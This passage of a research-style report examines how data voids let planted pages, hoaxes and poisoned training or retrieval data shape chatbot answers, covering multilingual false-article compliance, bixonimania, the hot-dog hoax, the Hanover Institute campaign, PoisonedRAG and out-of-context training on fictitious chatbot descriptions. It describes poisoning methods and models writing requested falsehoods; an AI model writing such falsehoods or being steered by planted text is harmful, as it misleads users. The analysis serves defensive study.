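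The audits also show that content does not pass freely between languages. Models described the Chinese government differently in Chinese and English, even though English dominates the training corpora. In the Llama experiment, instruction training in English did not remove what the model had learned from the scripted news.

These results suggest that a false story planted in Dagbani would probably mostly affect answers in Dagbani. One planted in English would compete with more text on most subjects, but if it did influence answers, it could reach speakers of many languages. This is an inference, because the Llama experiment and the audits measured favourable tone and vaccine ages, and neither followed a planted fact from one language to another.

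### Requests to write falsehoods

Chatbots may also produce more falsehoods in some languages because developers have trained them less thoroughly to refuse requests in those languages, which is a separate problem from missing text. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* with a dataset called GlobalLies. They took claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found false, turned them into 440 requests to write an article presenting the claim as true, and translated each request into eight languages. Native speakers then recorded whether each model complied or refused.

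Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o complied with most requests for articles even in English, where they generally refused most often. Llama wrote more than 97% of the articles requested in Nepali, whichever region the claim concerned, and GPT-4o often wrote all of those requested in Urdu. For claims about Nigeria, Llama complied with 69% of requests in English, 88% in Urdu and 100% in Nepali.

Igbo, a Nigerian language with less text than any other in the test, was an exception to the pattern. GPT-4o complied less often in Igbo than in the other lower-resource languages. Khan and colleagues guess that this may be because the model tends to refuse requests it understands poorly, but they did not test this.

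In a further test covering 195 countries, the researchers inserted the names of countries, cities and politicians into the same requests and collected 669,280 responses from Llama. A language model then sorted the responses into compliance and refusal. In English, Llama complied with 65.6% of requests about the United States and 83.3% of those about Eswatini. Compliance was higher for countries with a lower score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, though the correlation was modest (about −0.36). Khan and colleagues use the index as a stand-in for how much text exists about a country, but it also reflects many other differences between countries. Some claims are also more plausible in some places. One request asked for an article about two cases of Marburg virus, and a model might write that more readily about Eswatini than about Australia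 because outbreaks occur mainly in Africa.

Separate programs that screen users' requests also performed unevenly across languages. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, marked 42.6% of the English requests as unsafe, 50.3% of the Urdu requests and only 9.1% of the Igbo requests. It worked slightly better in Urdu than in English, even though GPT-4o complied most in Urdu. Neither refusals nor screening depended only on how much text was available in a language.

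In all these tests, the user supplies the falsehood and asks for an article about it. A model may write the article but still answer correctly when asked whether the claim is true. It may also refuse to write the article despite having learned other false claims from its training data. Available text more directly affects one of the remedies Khan and colleagues tried. Checking claims against retrieved documents reduced false articles by up to 53%, but the benefit varied widely between languages and regions because good sources were not equally available.

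### Ukrainian and Russian versions of one model

Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, found that a model adapted for Ukrainian speakers did not reject Russian war propaganda more firmly than one adapted for Russian speakers. They compared Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, with three versions that other developers had trained further. For each of ten disputed narratives, such as the claim that Ukraine's government is a "Nazi regime", each model divided 100% between the factual position and the Russian one. The researchers asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, with a detailed analytical prompt and a short conversational one.

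These are the averages for analytical prompts in Russian:

| Model | Adapted for | Probability given to the factual position |
|---|---|---|
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian, by a Bulgarian institute | 77.5% |
| Gemma 3 | Neither | 70% |
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |

On the "Nazi regime" claim, Saiga gave the factual position 95% and Lapa gave it 30%. Both listed much the same evidence, including the poor election results of Ukraine's far right, but Saiga labelled the Russian arguments propaganda, while Lapa presented them as a legitimate historical view.

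Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's additional training text was mostly literary and everyday Ukrainian, with little political argument, and that Saiga's may have included Russian-language journalism that rebuts these narratives. This is conjecture, because they did not examine either corpus. They also suggest that Lapa's additional training included little Russian text, so Lapa relied on what Gemma had learned. That could explain why Lapa did worst in Russian, but Lapa was also about 12 points below the four-model average in Ukrainian and 9.5 points below it in English.

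Two Ukrainian-oriented models got very different results, which shows that a model's national label is a poor guide to its answers. The results do not show that adapting a model to Ukrainian weakens it. The Russian results are also compatible with Waight and colleagues' account. Russian speakers are less concentrated under one government's control than Turkmen speakers are, and exiles and independent journalists publish in Russian, so a Russian corpus need not favour the Kremlin.

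The evidence is thin, since most of the comparisons use ten narratives and one model. The percentages can also be erratic. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma wrote that the evidence for this was "significantly stronger", but gave the claim a probability of 35%. With the conversational prompt, it gave 75%.

On Russia's annexation of Crimea, all four models gave the factual position exactly 75% in the analytical Russian test. Lapa never went below 60% on Russian forces' murder of civilians at Bucha in 2022. Kamińska and Klynina think that the large body of legal and forensic documentation on both subjects kept the answers stable, as abundant competing text should. For Crimea, another possible reason is that additional training left Gemma's original answer unchanged in two of the models, which gave word-for-word identical answers.

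## Invented terms and little-known names

A newly invented name is the most complete kind of data void. Its only documentation is what the inventor wrote, whereas abundant documentation may keep a model's answers about Crimea stable. The model has learned nothing about the name that could contradict the inventor's account, and a chatbot that searches the web for it finds only the pages the inventor planted. Nobody has written a correction either, because the people who might debunk the claims haven't heard them yet.

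A model splits a new word into familiar parts, which give it some information about the word. The ending "-mania", for example, suggests a psychiatric condition. Familiar words can also form a data void when nobody has combined them before, or when nobody has asked a particular question about a real person.

### An eye condition from two fake preprints

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented "bixonimania", a skin condition supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes. According to Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, her team uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, a site for papers that have not been peer reviewed. She also mentioned the word in a few blog posts. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she ran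 no mass campaign and expected so few mentions to have no effect.

She also made the fraud obvious. The lead author's name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", and he worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* lists the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad among the supposed funders. The result is more surprising than it would be for an ordinary hoax because the planted text disclosed that it was fake.

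Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* describes ChatGPT pointing to bixonimania, the invented disease. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) also names Google's Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, though that summary is machine-written.

The chatbots' answers depended heavily on how a user asked. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, such as pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after the conversation had ruled out other causes and turned to long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses. A patient who had never heard of bixonimania was fairly well protected, because only the name was a data void and the symptoms were already covered by text about real conditions.

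It is unclear whether the chatbots learned the word in training or found it by searching. Osmanovic Thunström credits training data from Common Crawl but also mentions that chatbots take live information from the internet. She says she noticed "immediately" that they had picked up the blogs and preprints, which suggests searching, because training takes months. Asking the same models with search switched off would have helped to distinguish the two, but she does not describe doing this.

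Other researchers then cited the fake work, and a peer-reviewed journal article called bixonimania an emerging condition that affects the skin around the eyes. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made chatbots treat the disease as more real, which is plausible, though she gives no before-and-after measurement. The article did make the claim look better supported, because it now appeared in a source that the hoaxers had not written.

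Both preprints are now offline, and a search for the word can find articles that explain the hoax. But the word remains in papers that cited the preprints and in any model that had already learned it.

### A phrase from a scanning error

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase made of ordinary scientific words, and no technique has that name. Electron microscopy is a standard way to image very small things, and biologists call a cell vegetative when it is growing rather than forming spores. Abel (2025), in *How "Vegetative Electron Microscopy" Ended Up In Our AI*, traces the phrase to a bad scan and a mistranslation, and reports that it appeared in more than two dozen published papers.

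Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the history of "vegetative electron microscopy" in an article for The Conversation, *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*. Software digitising two papers from the 1950s read straight across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The phrase turned up again in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique. The Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

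The three researchers tested which models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. The researchers think Common Crawl is the most likely source, but they could not inspect the training data.

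This is better evidence for the training route than the bixonimania case is, because GPT-3 could not search the web. But completing a passage is an easy test, and like Allen-Zhu and Li's single-text models, GPT-3 may have been able to produce the phrase only in its original context. No one outside OpenAI knows how many copies of the scanned papers were in the training data, so the phrase may have appeared there many more times than the handful of known sources would suggest.

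Nobody planted the phrase. It probably spread further when scientists used chatbots to write or polish their papers, which then became possible training text for later models. After the phrase attracted attention, a Springer Nature journal retracted one paper containing it, and Elsevier corrected another. Articles about the mistake now compete with the papers that use the phrase seriously, but they also repeat it in text that future models may be trained on.

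### Descriptions of fictitious chatbots

The name of a new AI system is also an invented term. The first descriptions of the system may come from its developer, a reviewer or someone who dislikes it, and later models may train on all of them. If a model treats one of these descriptions as an account of how it should behave, the description could affect what the model does as well as what it says.

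In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models from the GPT-3 and LLaMA families on descriptions of chatbots that did not exist. One was Pangolin, described as a chatbot from an invented company called Latent that answered in German. The training text included no examples of Pangolin answering in German. At test time, the prompt named Pangolin and asked an ordinary question in English, without mentioning German. Models could still answer in German.

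This behaviour appeared only when the researchers added varied paraphrases, a few hundred per chatbot, written by another language model. Repeating one description did not produce it. Larger models did better. The result fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding about biographies, but this task is harder because the model has to turn a statement about a name into an action. A single launch announcement copied across many websites would probably not produce the behaviour.

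The invented names made the experiment easier to interpret, because the models could not already have learned how Pangolin behaved. They also made the task easier than it would be with an established chatbot that has been described thousands of times. As in the 250-document study, the planted text reached the models unfiltered.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in pretraining rather than fine-tuning in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on corpora with different amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Extra synthetic documents about misbehaving AI increased misaligned behaviour. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training to turn the models into assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them.

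AI in general is far from a data void, so this follow-up shows that descriptions can influence behaviour even on a widely covered subject if there are enough of them. It does not show that an outsider could publish enough, because the researchers chose the synthetic documents' share of the corpus. An outsider would find an obscure name easier to target. A famous company's new model gets extensive coverage within days of its announcement, while a small company's chatbot may never have more than a few pages written about it.

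### A hot dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, published a page on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing an invented contest in South Dakota, and filled the other places with made-up journalists and real ones who had agreed to take part. The page took him 20 minutes to write. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within a day, while Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

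Germain was a real person with many published articles, so the void was the question rather than his name. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed a flat line for search interest in the topic. That shows only that hardly anyone had searched for it, but it seems unlikely that many people had written about it either.

The chatbots must have found the page by searching, since no model could have trained on it within a day. The title *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) is therefore misleading about how these first answers arose, although the page could enter a training corpus later.

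A reader's comment under Schneier's post, dated 25 February, quotes an answer from xAI's chatbot Grok. The answer still called Germain the reigning champion, but added that he was "self-proclaimed" and that his article was deliberately fake. By then Germain had published his own account of the hoax, so chatbots could find a page that contradicted his first one. One anonymous comment about one answer is weak evidence, but this change would be expected once competing text exists.

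Corrections don't always help, though. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title from Germain by publishing an article about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot she tested still named Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests this happened because his BBC article repeated the claim even while calling it false, and several blogs had mentioned it too. If he is right, some systems treated a debunking as further support. Other explanations are possible, such as the difference between the two websites. Either way, Notopoulos was no longer filling a data void, because Germain's claim was already online.

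He had also published a page about invented traffic police who were supposedly brilliant at hula-hooping. During the interview, his host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched Google for the best of them. The AI Overview listed Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who used hoops to direct traffic, and Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami. Exposing one hoax does not fill the data void that a new claim opens.

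Companies use the same method to sell things. Germain describes finding answers about a medical product that were based on a fake study a company had put online. He also recalls research in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, about 44% of the time, cited a list in which a company had ranked itself first. He does not name the research, and many such markets have plenty of independent reviews, so the figure does not measure how often chatbots fall into data voids. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

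### The Hanover Institute

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy presents itself as an American research organisation, but it names no staff and appears to have no legal existence. Jacob Wendler of Politico published the first investigation of it on 14 August 2026, according to NoonPost. The site published 124 reports totalling more than 560,000 words between 6 and 14 August, according to a Guardian count cited in *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026). It published 73 of those reports on just two days. Nearly every headline was a question of the kind people type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?"

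The site carries a disclosure that Piro, an American production company, created it for the Israeli government's advertising agency. US law requires agents of foreign governments to register their work, and Arab News' *How Israel is trying to shape what AI tells users about Gaza* reports that the filings describe a $100,000 campaign. According to Responsible Statecraft, Piro has received a total of $900,000 from Israel.

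The site's aim of influencing AI models is inferred, though the evidence is strong. The Siasat Daily's *Israel seeks to influence AI responses on Gaza* says that Piro's filing does not explicitly mention this aim. Piro's co-founder told Politico that his company was hired to put accurate, sourced information on the public record. But Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", and the site seems to have been built or hosted with tools from Res, a company that helps brands get recommendations from AI models. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the articles as AI-written. A detection program classified all 12 reports that Responsible Statecraft tested as AI-written, 11 of them with high confidence, but such programs can be wrong.

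Few subjects have had more written about them in English than the Gaza war, so it was not a data void. The Hanover Institute's *How Gaza-War Headlines Name the Agent of Violence* (2026) analyses 1,976 headlines about the war, a method that depends on abundant coverage. Other reports draw on the World Bank, United Nations agencies and Amnesty International. The reports' 560,000 words come to less than a million tokens, a tiny share of an English corpus.

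The question format could exploit wording that few other pages use, as hostile pages do with problematic queries. That seems unlikely for "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?", since journalists, lawyers and human rights groups have asked the same question in similar words, but more likely for narrow questions, such as how headlines name the agent of violence. The only clear data void was for the institute's name. Until Politico published its article, someone who looked the institute up would have found little beyond what it had written about itself.

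The reports mostly rely on emphasis rather than false statements. The Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) opens by saying that no court has entered a verdict. The Guardian found similar wording in 20 reports. It also found that 88 reports cited the same 2022 study of antisemitic Facebook comments, a total of 454 times. A chatbot that relied on such a report could give accurate facts and still leave a one-sided impression.

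Politico asked ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search-connected chatbot, neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism, and both cited the institute. Arab News rightly says that this does not show a systematic change in the answers. A citation proves that the chatbot retrieved the page. To show that the page affected the answers, testers would have to compare answers to the same questions with and without it among the retrieved documents. Because the subject has so many other sources, the answers might have been almost the same without the page.

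Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, suspects that the larger aim is to get into training data. He told the Guardian that a chatbot would then repeat the material without citing a source that users could check (Cakirtekin, 2026, *Pro-Israel website publishes hundreds of reports to shape responses of AI chatbots*). So far that is only a possibility, since even Claude Fable 5.1's training data end before the Guardian's count begins.

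Osher Cohen, a cybersecurity specialist interviewed by Globes, doubts that uploading thousands of articles is enough to control what ChatGPT answers, because chatbots rank, filter and cross-check their sources. Germain got his claim repeated as fact with one page that took him 20 minutes, whereas a campaign with 124 reports has so far been shown to gain only citations. This contrast fits Cohen's view and suggests that a data void helps, but the two cases are too different to show how much.

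After Politico contacted Res, a copy of the institute's homepage on the company's servers went offline. The investigations have also filled the void around the institute's name with independent accounts of who paid for it. These accounts will help a user only if the chatbot mentions the institute and either the user or the chatbot looks it up.

### The failures that nobody reports

People who fail to fool a chatbot rarely write about it. Suppose 50 people each plant one page about a different invented topic, and each page has a 10% chance of getting its claim repeated. On average, five succeed, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. If only those who succeed publish their results, readers see a success rate of 100% instead of 10%.

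This kind of selection affects all the real cases. Osmanovic Thunström expected her preprints to be ignored, and if they had been, bixonimania would probably have remained an example in her lectures. Software has misread many pages of old journals, and "vegetative electron microscopy" is known because it is one of the few errors that resurfaced in print. Germain did report that Claude did not repeat his claim. Notopoulos's failed attempt also became public, but mainly because she was challenging a hoax that was already famous.

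A tester who keeps rewording a question until the planted claim appears has shown that a chatbot can produce the claim, but not that an ordinary user is likely to see it. Osmanovic Thunström was open about how long her conversations took to reach bixonimania. Readers can learn little about the risk from a screenshot unless they also know how many questions the tester asked, how many systems the tester tried and how many answers omitted the claim.

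One successful demonstration is enough to show that a chatbot can take a diagnosis from a paper that openly states it is fake, or that a search-connected chatbot sometimes accepts a claim from a single source. Measuring how often this happens requires a fixed list of invented topics and questions, chosen before anyone sees the answers, with every failure counted. A controlled test with 56 invented topics comes much closer to that than any of the famous hoaxes.

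## What search-connected chatbots do when only one page exists

A planted page has to pass several stages before anything from it appears in a chatbot's answer. A lack of other text makes most of these stages easier to pass.

### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks what the "Mandate Skew Index" is. Guerra and colleagues made up this term for their experiment to name the gap between vote share and power in government.

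If the chatbot answers without searching, a page that went online last week cannot affect the answer. But a model that has never trained on the term has little to answer from, so the chatbot is more likely to search.

The model then turns the question into search queries. In logs from September and October 2025, ChatGPT sent several batches of queries, but Guerra and colleagues could not find a reliable rule for how it worded them. An invented term is usually the most distinctive part of a question, so at least one query will probably contain it.

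A search engine looks for matches in its index, so it cannot return a page it has not indexed, even if no other page mentions the term.

Many systems then rank the pages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A page ranks higher the closer its numbers are to the query's. Search engines also look for signs of reputation, such as links from other sites. A new page on a well-covered subject competes with thousands of established ones, but a new page on the Mandate Skew Index competes only with election pages that never mention the index.

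The chatbot opens some of the ranked pages and cites fewer. In an analysis of difficult research questions, Guerra and colleagues compared 229 pages that ChatGPT had cited with 9,358 that it had retrieved but not cited. One more page about elections could easily go uncited among so many, but the only page that defines the term is an obvious one to cite.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news. More than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot had found the wrong source or no relevant one. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always extracted the right answer. In a data void, this skill helps whoever planted the text, because the chatbot accurately reports a false page and finds nothing that contradicts it.

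Finally, the chatbot adds links. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, recorded the links that three chatbots gave with answers to mental health questions. Perplexity showed about ten sources almost every time because it displays a fixed number of source cards. The number of links is therefore a poor guide to how many independent pages cover the subject.

### One page for each of 56 topics

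Guerra and colleagues began with 90 invented claims about business, health, law, politics and technology. They discarded claims that might do harm, overlapped with existing conspiracy theories or covered subjects that already had too much text about them, which left 56. Each of the five types of void had ten to twelve topics.

The researchers published one page on each topic. ChatGPT wrote the pages, each 700 to 1,000 words long, and two of the researchers checked them. Every page contained distinctive made-up details, such as a professor or a safety study, so the researchers could recognise its content even in an answer without a link.

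Before the pages went online, the team asked ChatGPT about 23 of the topics, picked at random. Seventeen answers denied that the topic existed, and six related it to something real. Three of those six also made unsupported claims, so a chatbot may partly fill a data void even without planted text.

The team then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, all with web search, a question about each topic in neutral, excited and sceptical versions. In one neutral question, a supposed visitor to the Singapore Airshow asked why so many small aircraft were red. The final 504 responses date from 25 days after the pages went online.

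The page's content or link appeared in 156 responses (31%). In 144 of these, the chatbot used the content and linked to the page. In five it used the content without a link, and in seven it only listed the link. For the 41 topics on sites with medium or high visibility, the rate was 42.3%. The pages for the other 15 topics were on low-visibility sites and never appeared.

These percentages are for a single response. In Guerra and colleagues' results for individual topics, 33 of the 41 pages on the more visible sites appeared in at least one of the nine responses. A journalist who tried all nine combinations of chatbot and tone could therefore have reported a success for four in five topics, though a user who asked once would have seen the page less than half the time.

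Asking the same question on another day could also change the outcome. Between the last two daily runs, the outcome changed for 14% to 18% of topics, depending on the chatbot. Over the last five days, it changed at least once for 23% to 34% of topics.

### The site mattered more than the writing

High visibility meant a web domain more than six years old, with existing links and automatic indexing. Medium visibility meant a new site that the researchers submitted to Google by hand, and low visibility meant a new site that they left for search engines to discover. The table shows how often the page appeared.

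| Chatbot | High visibility (20 topics) | Medium visibility (21 topics) | Low visibility (15 topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| All three | 56% | 29% | 0% |

Guerra and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the chatbots and concluded that switching would not protect users much. That holds on average, but the chatbots seem to differ in how much they depend on a site's visibility. Gemini surfaced pages from the established site more than five times as often as pages from the new ones, while ChatGPT surfaced both about equally. All three chatbots received the same questions, so the choice of topics cannot explain this difference. Gemini and ChatGPT may search different indexes. Gemini uses Google Search, but the researchers could not determine what ChatGPT uses.

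The low-visibility pages may have scored zero because they never entered an index, so the result does not show that the chatbots recognised them as untrustworthy. The experiment also does not show which part of visibility matters, because the established site differed from the new ones in age, links and indexing. It still helps to explain the speed of the hot dog hoax, because Thomas Germain's own website probably gave his page a better start than a new site would have.

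The wording of the pages made no detectable difference. Marketers now practise "generative engine optimisation", writing pages so that chatbots are more likely to cite them. Guerra and colleagues had found, in their analysis of research questions, that ChatGPT more often retrieved or cited pages with any of five features, including statistics and an early summary. They gave all five features to 46 of their planted pages and none to the other ten. The pages with the features did slightly worse, if anything, and a statistical test ruled out a large effect in either direction. With only ten pages in the smaller group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

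A likely reason is that optimisation helps a page compete with other pages, and these pages had almost no competition. Advice that works for topics with many competing pages may be irrelevant in a data void.

### Breaking news and conspiracy questions

The type of void also mattered. Adding up Guerra and colleagues' results for individual topics gives these rates:

| Type of void | Topics | Responses in which the page appeared |
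|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | 10 | 49% |
| Strategic new terms | 11 | 33% |
| Outdated terms | 12 | 29% |
| Fragmented concepts | 12 | 27% |
| Problematic queries | 11 | 19% |

The types had different mixes of sites, so their raw rates were not quite comparable, and the researchers adjusted for visibility and the other factors. The odds that a page would appear (the probability that it does divided by the probability that it does not) were about 3.6 times the average for breaking news and 0.3 times the average for problematic queries. The other three types did not differ reliably from the average. Each type had only about a dozen topics, so the ranking is less certain than one might expect from 504 responses.

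Guerra and colleagues attached most of their breaking-news claims to conferences, trade fairs and similar events to avoid exploiting a real crisis. One page claimed that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding, and all nine responses cited it. The researchers suggest that the pages benefited from being recent and connected to a real event, but did not test this.

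A mass shooting or an election would attract far more coverage than a trade fair. The experiment included one heavily covered story, the Epstein files, to which the researchers attached a nonsensical claim about a company that sells acrylic nails. The page containing that claim appeared in one of the nine responses on the topic. Competing text should make a planted page appear less often, but this was a single topic on a medium-visibility site. A page about a fungus-based plastic on a similar site also appeared only once, even though it had no famous story to compete with.

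The questions based on conspiracy theories contained the accusation. One asked why governments were using 5G towers to push people into rural areas. The planted page supporting that story never appeared, even though it was on the established site. By contrast, a page about companies that set their marketing budgets by how excited their teams are appeared in eight of nine responses. The researchers think loaded questions may trigger safeguards or make the chatbots more cautious. Possibly, so much has already been written to debunk 5G conspiracy theories that the subject was not much of a void, even though the invented detail was new.

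### Sceptical questions and warnings

The page appeared in 28% of responses to sceptical questions, slightly less often than for neutral questions (31%) or excited ones (34%), but the differences were not statistically significant. Guerra and colleagues could rule out that any tone doubled or halved the odds of the page appearing, relative to the average of all three tones. Two tones could still differ from each other by more than a factor of two.

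The question's tone made a bigger difference to whether the chatbot warned the user. Of the 149 responses that used or cited the page, 40 (26.8%) contained a warning or hedge about it. The share was 41% for sceptical questions, 25% for excited ones and 16% for neutral ones. After a sceptical question, ChatGPT added a warning in 54% of cases and Gemini in 29%. These figures count even a remark that a claim was "not widely covered" as a warning.

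The remaining 109 responses used or cited the page without any warning. They make up 22% of all 504 responses, or 30% of those about topics on the more visible sites. These figures are more useful for judging the risk of being misled than the headline rates of 31% and 42.3%, which also count answers that doubted the page.

### What the experiment leaves open

Even an answer without a warning does not necessarily endorse the planted claim. The researchers counted a page as cited whenever the answer linked to it in the text, and they did not score how firmly the answer supported the claim. They also did not test the answers on human readers, so the results don't show how many people would believe the claim or act on it.

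The questions also favored the planted pages, because every one contained the planted term or claim. The researchers assumed that someone had already persuaded the user to look it up. They did not test questions that leave the term out, such as their own example of a parent who asks which supplements are safe for children without naming Ulvexa. Wording mattered with bixonimania too, since chatbots gave ordinary diagnoses when the user described only symptoms.

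When Guerra and colleagues reworded the neutral questions to include two more phrases from each planted page, the page appeared in 38% to 39% of responses, up from 29% to 32%. People who repeat a rumour in the words they heard are therefore somewhat more likely to find the page behind it.

A false detail in a question can mislead a chatbot even when good sources exist. Suzgun and colleagues altered small details in questions about real news, as a user with a poor memory might. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on accurate questions scored 19% to 70% on the altered ones, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A correct BBC article was online for those questions. A data void has no such article, so a false assumption in the question and a false page in the results can support each other.

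The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison with well-covered topics. Guerra and colleagues explain that a fair comparison is difficult because topics also differ so much in other ways. After accounting for the factors they studied, they found that about 37% of the remaining variation in success came from differences between topics. Publishing false claims about vaccines to see whether chatbots repeat them would also raise ethical problems. Audits of Kremlin-linked claims compare more and less familiar stories, but the auditors did not control what was online.

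The experiment therefore shows that one page can be enough to exploit a data void. Nobody knows how often the same chatbots would have surfaced a single planted page on a subject with thousands of other pages, so the experiment does not measure how much a data void increases the risk.

### Planted passages among genuine ones

Experiments with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions using documents it retrieves, show that a planted text can succeed without a void. These experiments use closed document collections. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), attackers chose a question and a false answer, then added five texts supporting that answer to a collection of millions. The model gave the false answer 90% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question and reported better results than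 earlier attacks.

Unlike someone who publishes on the web, these attackers knew which question they were targeting and put their texts directly into the collection, without waiting for a crawler or building up a site's reputation. Their success rates therefore don't predict how well such attacks would work on ChatGPT or Gemini, but they show that millions of other documents offer little protection if those documents do not reach the model.

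The arithmetic differs from that of training, where one planted page against 10,000 accurate ones has almost no influence. In retrieval, the model reads only a few passages. If s of them are planted and r contradict the planted claim, the planted share of the relevant text is:

s/(s + r)

Suppose the chatbot gives the model five passages, one of them planted. If the other four contradict the planted claim, 20% of the passages that address the claim are planted, whether the web has four accurate pages or 10,000. If the other four cover related subjects and never mention the claim, the figure is 100%. A data void makes the 100% case almost certain, but it can also happen on a well-covered subject if the planted page matches the question's wording and the accurate pages do not.

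The share is only a rough guide to the answer, because models do not simply count passages. It suggests that the first accurate page to reach the model would help most, by cutting the planted share from 100% to 50%, and that each further one would help less. Accurate pages would have no effect unless the search returned them.

Researchers could test this without using a real controversy. They could publish one page about an invented subject, ask chatbots about it, then add one, two and five pages that contradict the first, and ask again each time. The topic would stay the same, which would avoid the problem Guerra and colleagues describe.

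### Pages in the language of the question

A contradicting page may exist in another language and still not reach the model. For *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2024) invented a festival and a war and produced two differing sets of documents about each. They translated everything into English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, for a total of 170 documents. Eight embedding models then ranked the documents for questions in each language. On average, 68% of the top ten were in the language of the question, compared with the roughly 20% expected if language had made no difference.

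The researchers tested the writing stage separately by giving language models one document from each set, usually in different languages. The answers drew on the document in the question's language 42% of the time and on the one in the other language 30% of the time. Another 9% used both, and about 20% matched neither.

The preference was strongest when the two documents contradicted each other, with 35% of answers following the document in the question's language and 12% following the foreign one. When only one document contained the relevant fact, its language made little difference. This makes it harder for English pages to correct a false page in another language, because the preference is strongest where a correction is needed. However, Sharma and colleagues used models from 2024 and did not test any very small languages.

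Developers have good reasons to let chatbots favour pages in the user's language, even though this can help a planted page. *MLAIRE* (2026) compared passages with the same meaning and found that models answered more accurately when the passage was in the language of the question than when it was in English. It also cites research showing that people prefer search results in their own language.

Other studies have found a preference for English, but this may be largely because English sources contain more of the answers. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, used translated questions whose answers they could trace to particular Wikipedia pages. The English edition contained the relevant passage for 73% of the questions, while each of the other editions they checked contained it for less than 2%. As one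 would expect, translating a question into English before searching often helped. For Chinese questions, it raised one model's accuracy score from 38% to 60%.

After adjusting for where the evidence was, Park and colleagues concluded that retrieval systems fundamentally favour documents in the language of the question. But in their own figures, the question's language had the highest adjusted score for only four of the eight languages (English, Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese). English scored highest for French, Italian and Spanish questions, and Japanese narrowly scored highest for Korean ones.

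Models may also be less likely to cite a document correctly if it is in a small language. Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, gave six open models English questions with several relevant documents and changed the language of only the document that the model should cite. Accuracy fell by an average of 8 percentage points when that document was in Spanish, 18 when it was in Bengali and 24 when it was in Swahili. In a further test with one relevant and one irrelevant document, models chose the relevant one less often when it was in another language and the irrelevant one was in English.

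When the researchers also translated the questions, the result partly reversed. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the right document was in the question's language and all the others were in English. A lone planted page in a small language would be in a similar position if the other search results were in English. But 28 of 48 is a modest majority, and the pattern was clearest for French, which has plenty of text.

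### When no page exists in the language

When no document exists in the language of the question, systems tend to use documents in larger languages. Sharma and colleagues found that answers then drew on an English document 49% of the time, a German one 44% and an Arabic one 40%, with Chinese and Hindi in between. These gaps are fairly small, and the ranking stage was less predictable, since some embedding models ranked Arabic as the second language and others English. *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025) warns that such preferences can make a system overlook relevant documents in smaller languages, so a chatbot may rely on foreign text even when local text exists.

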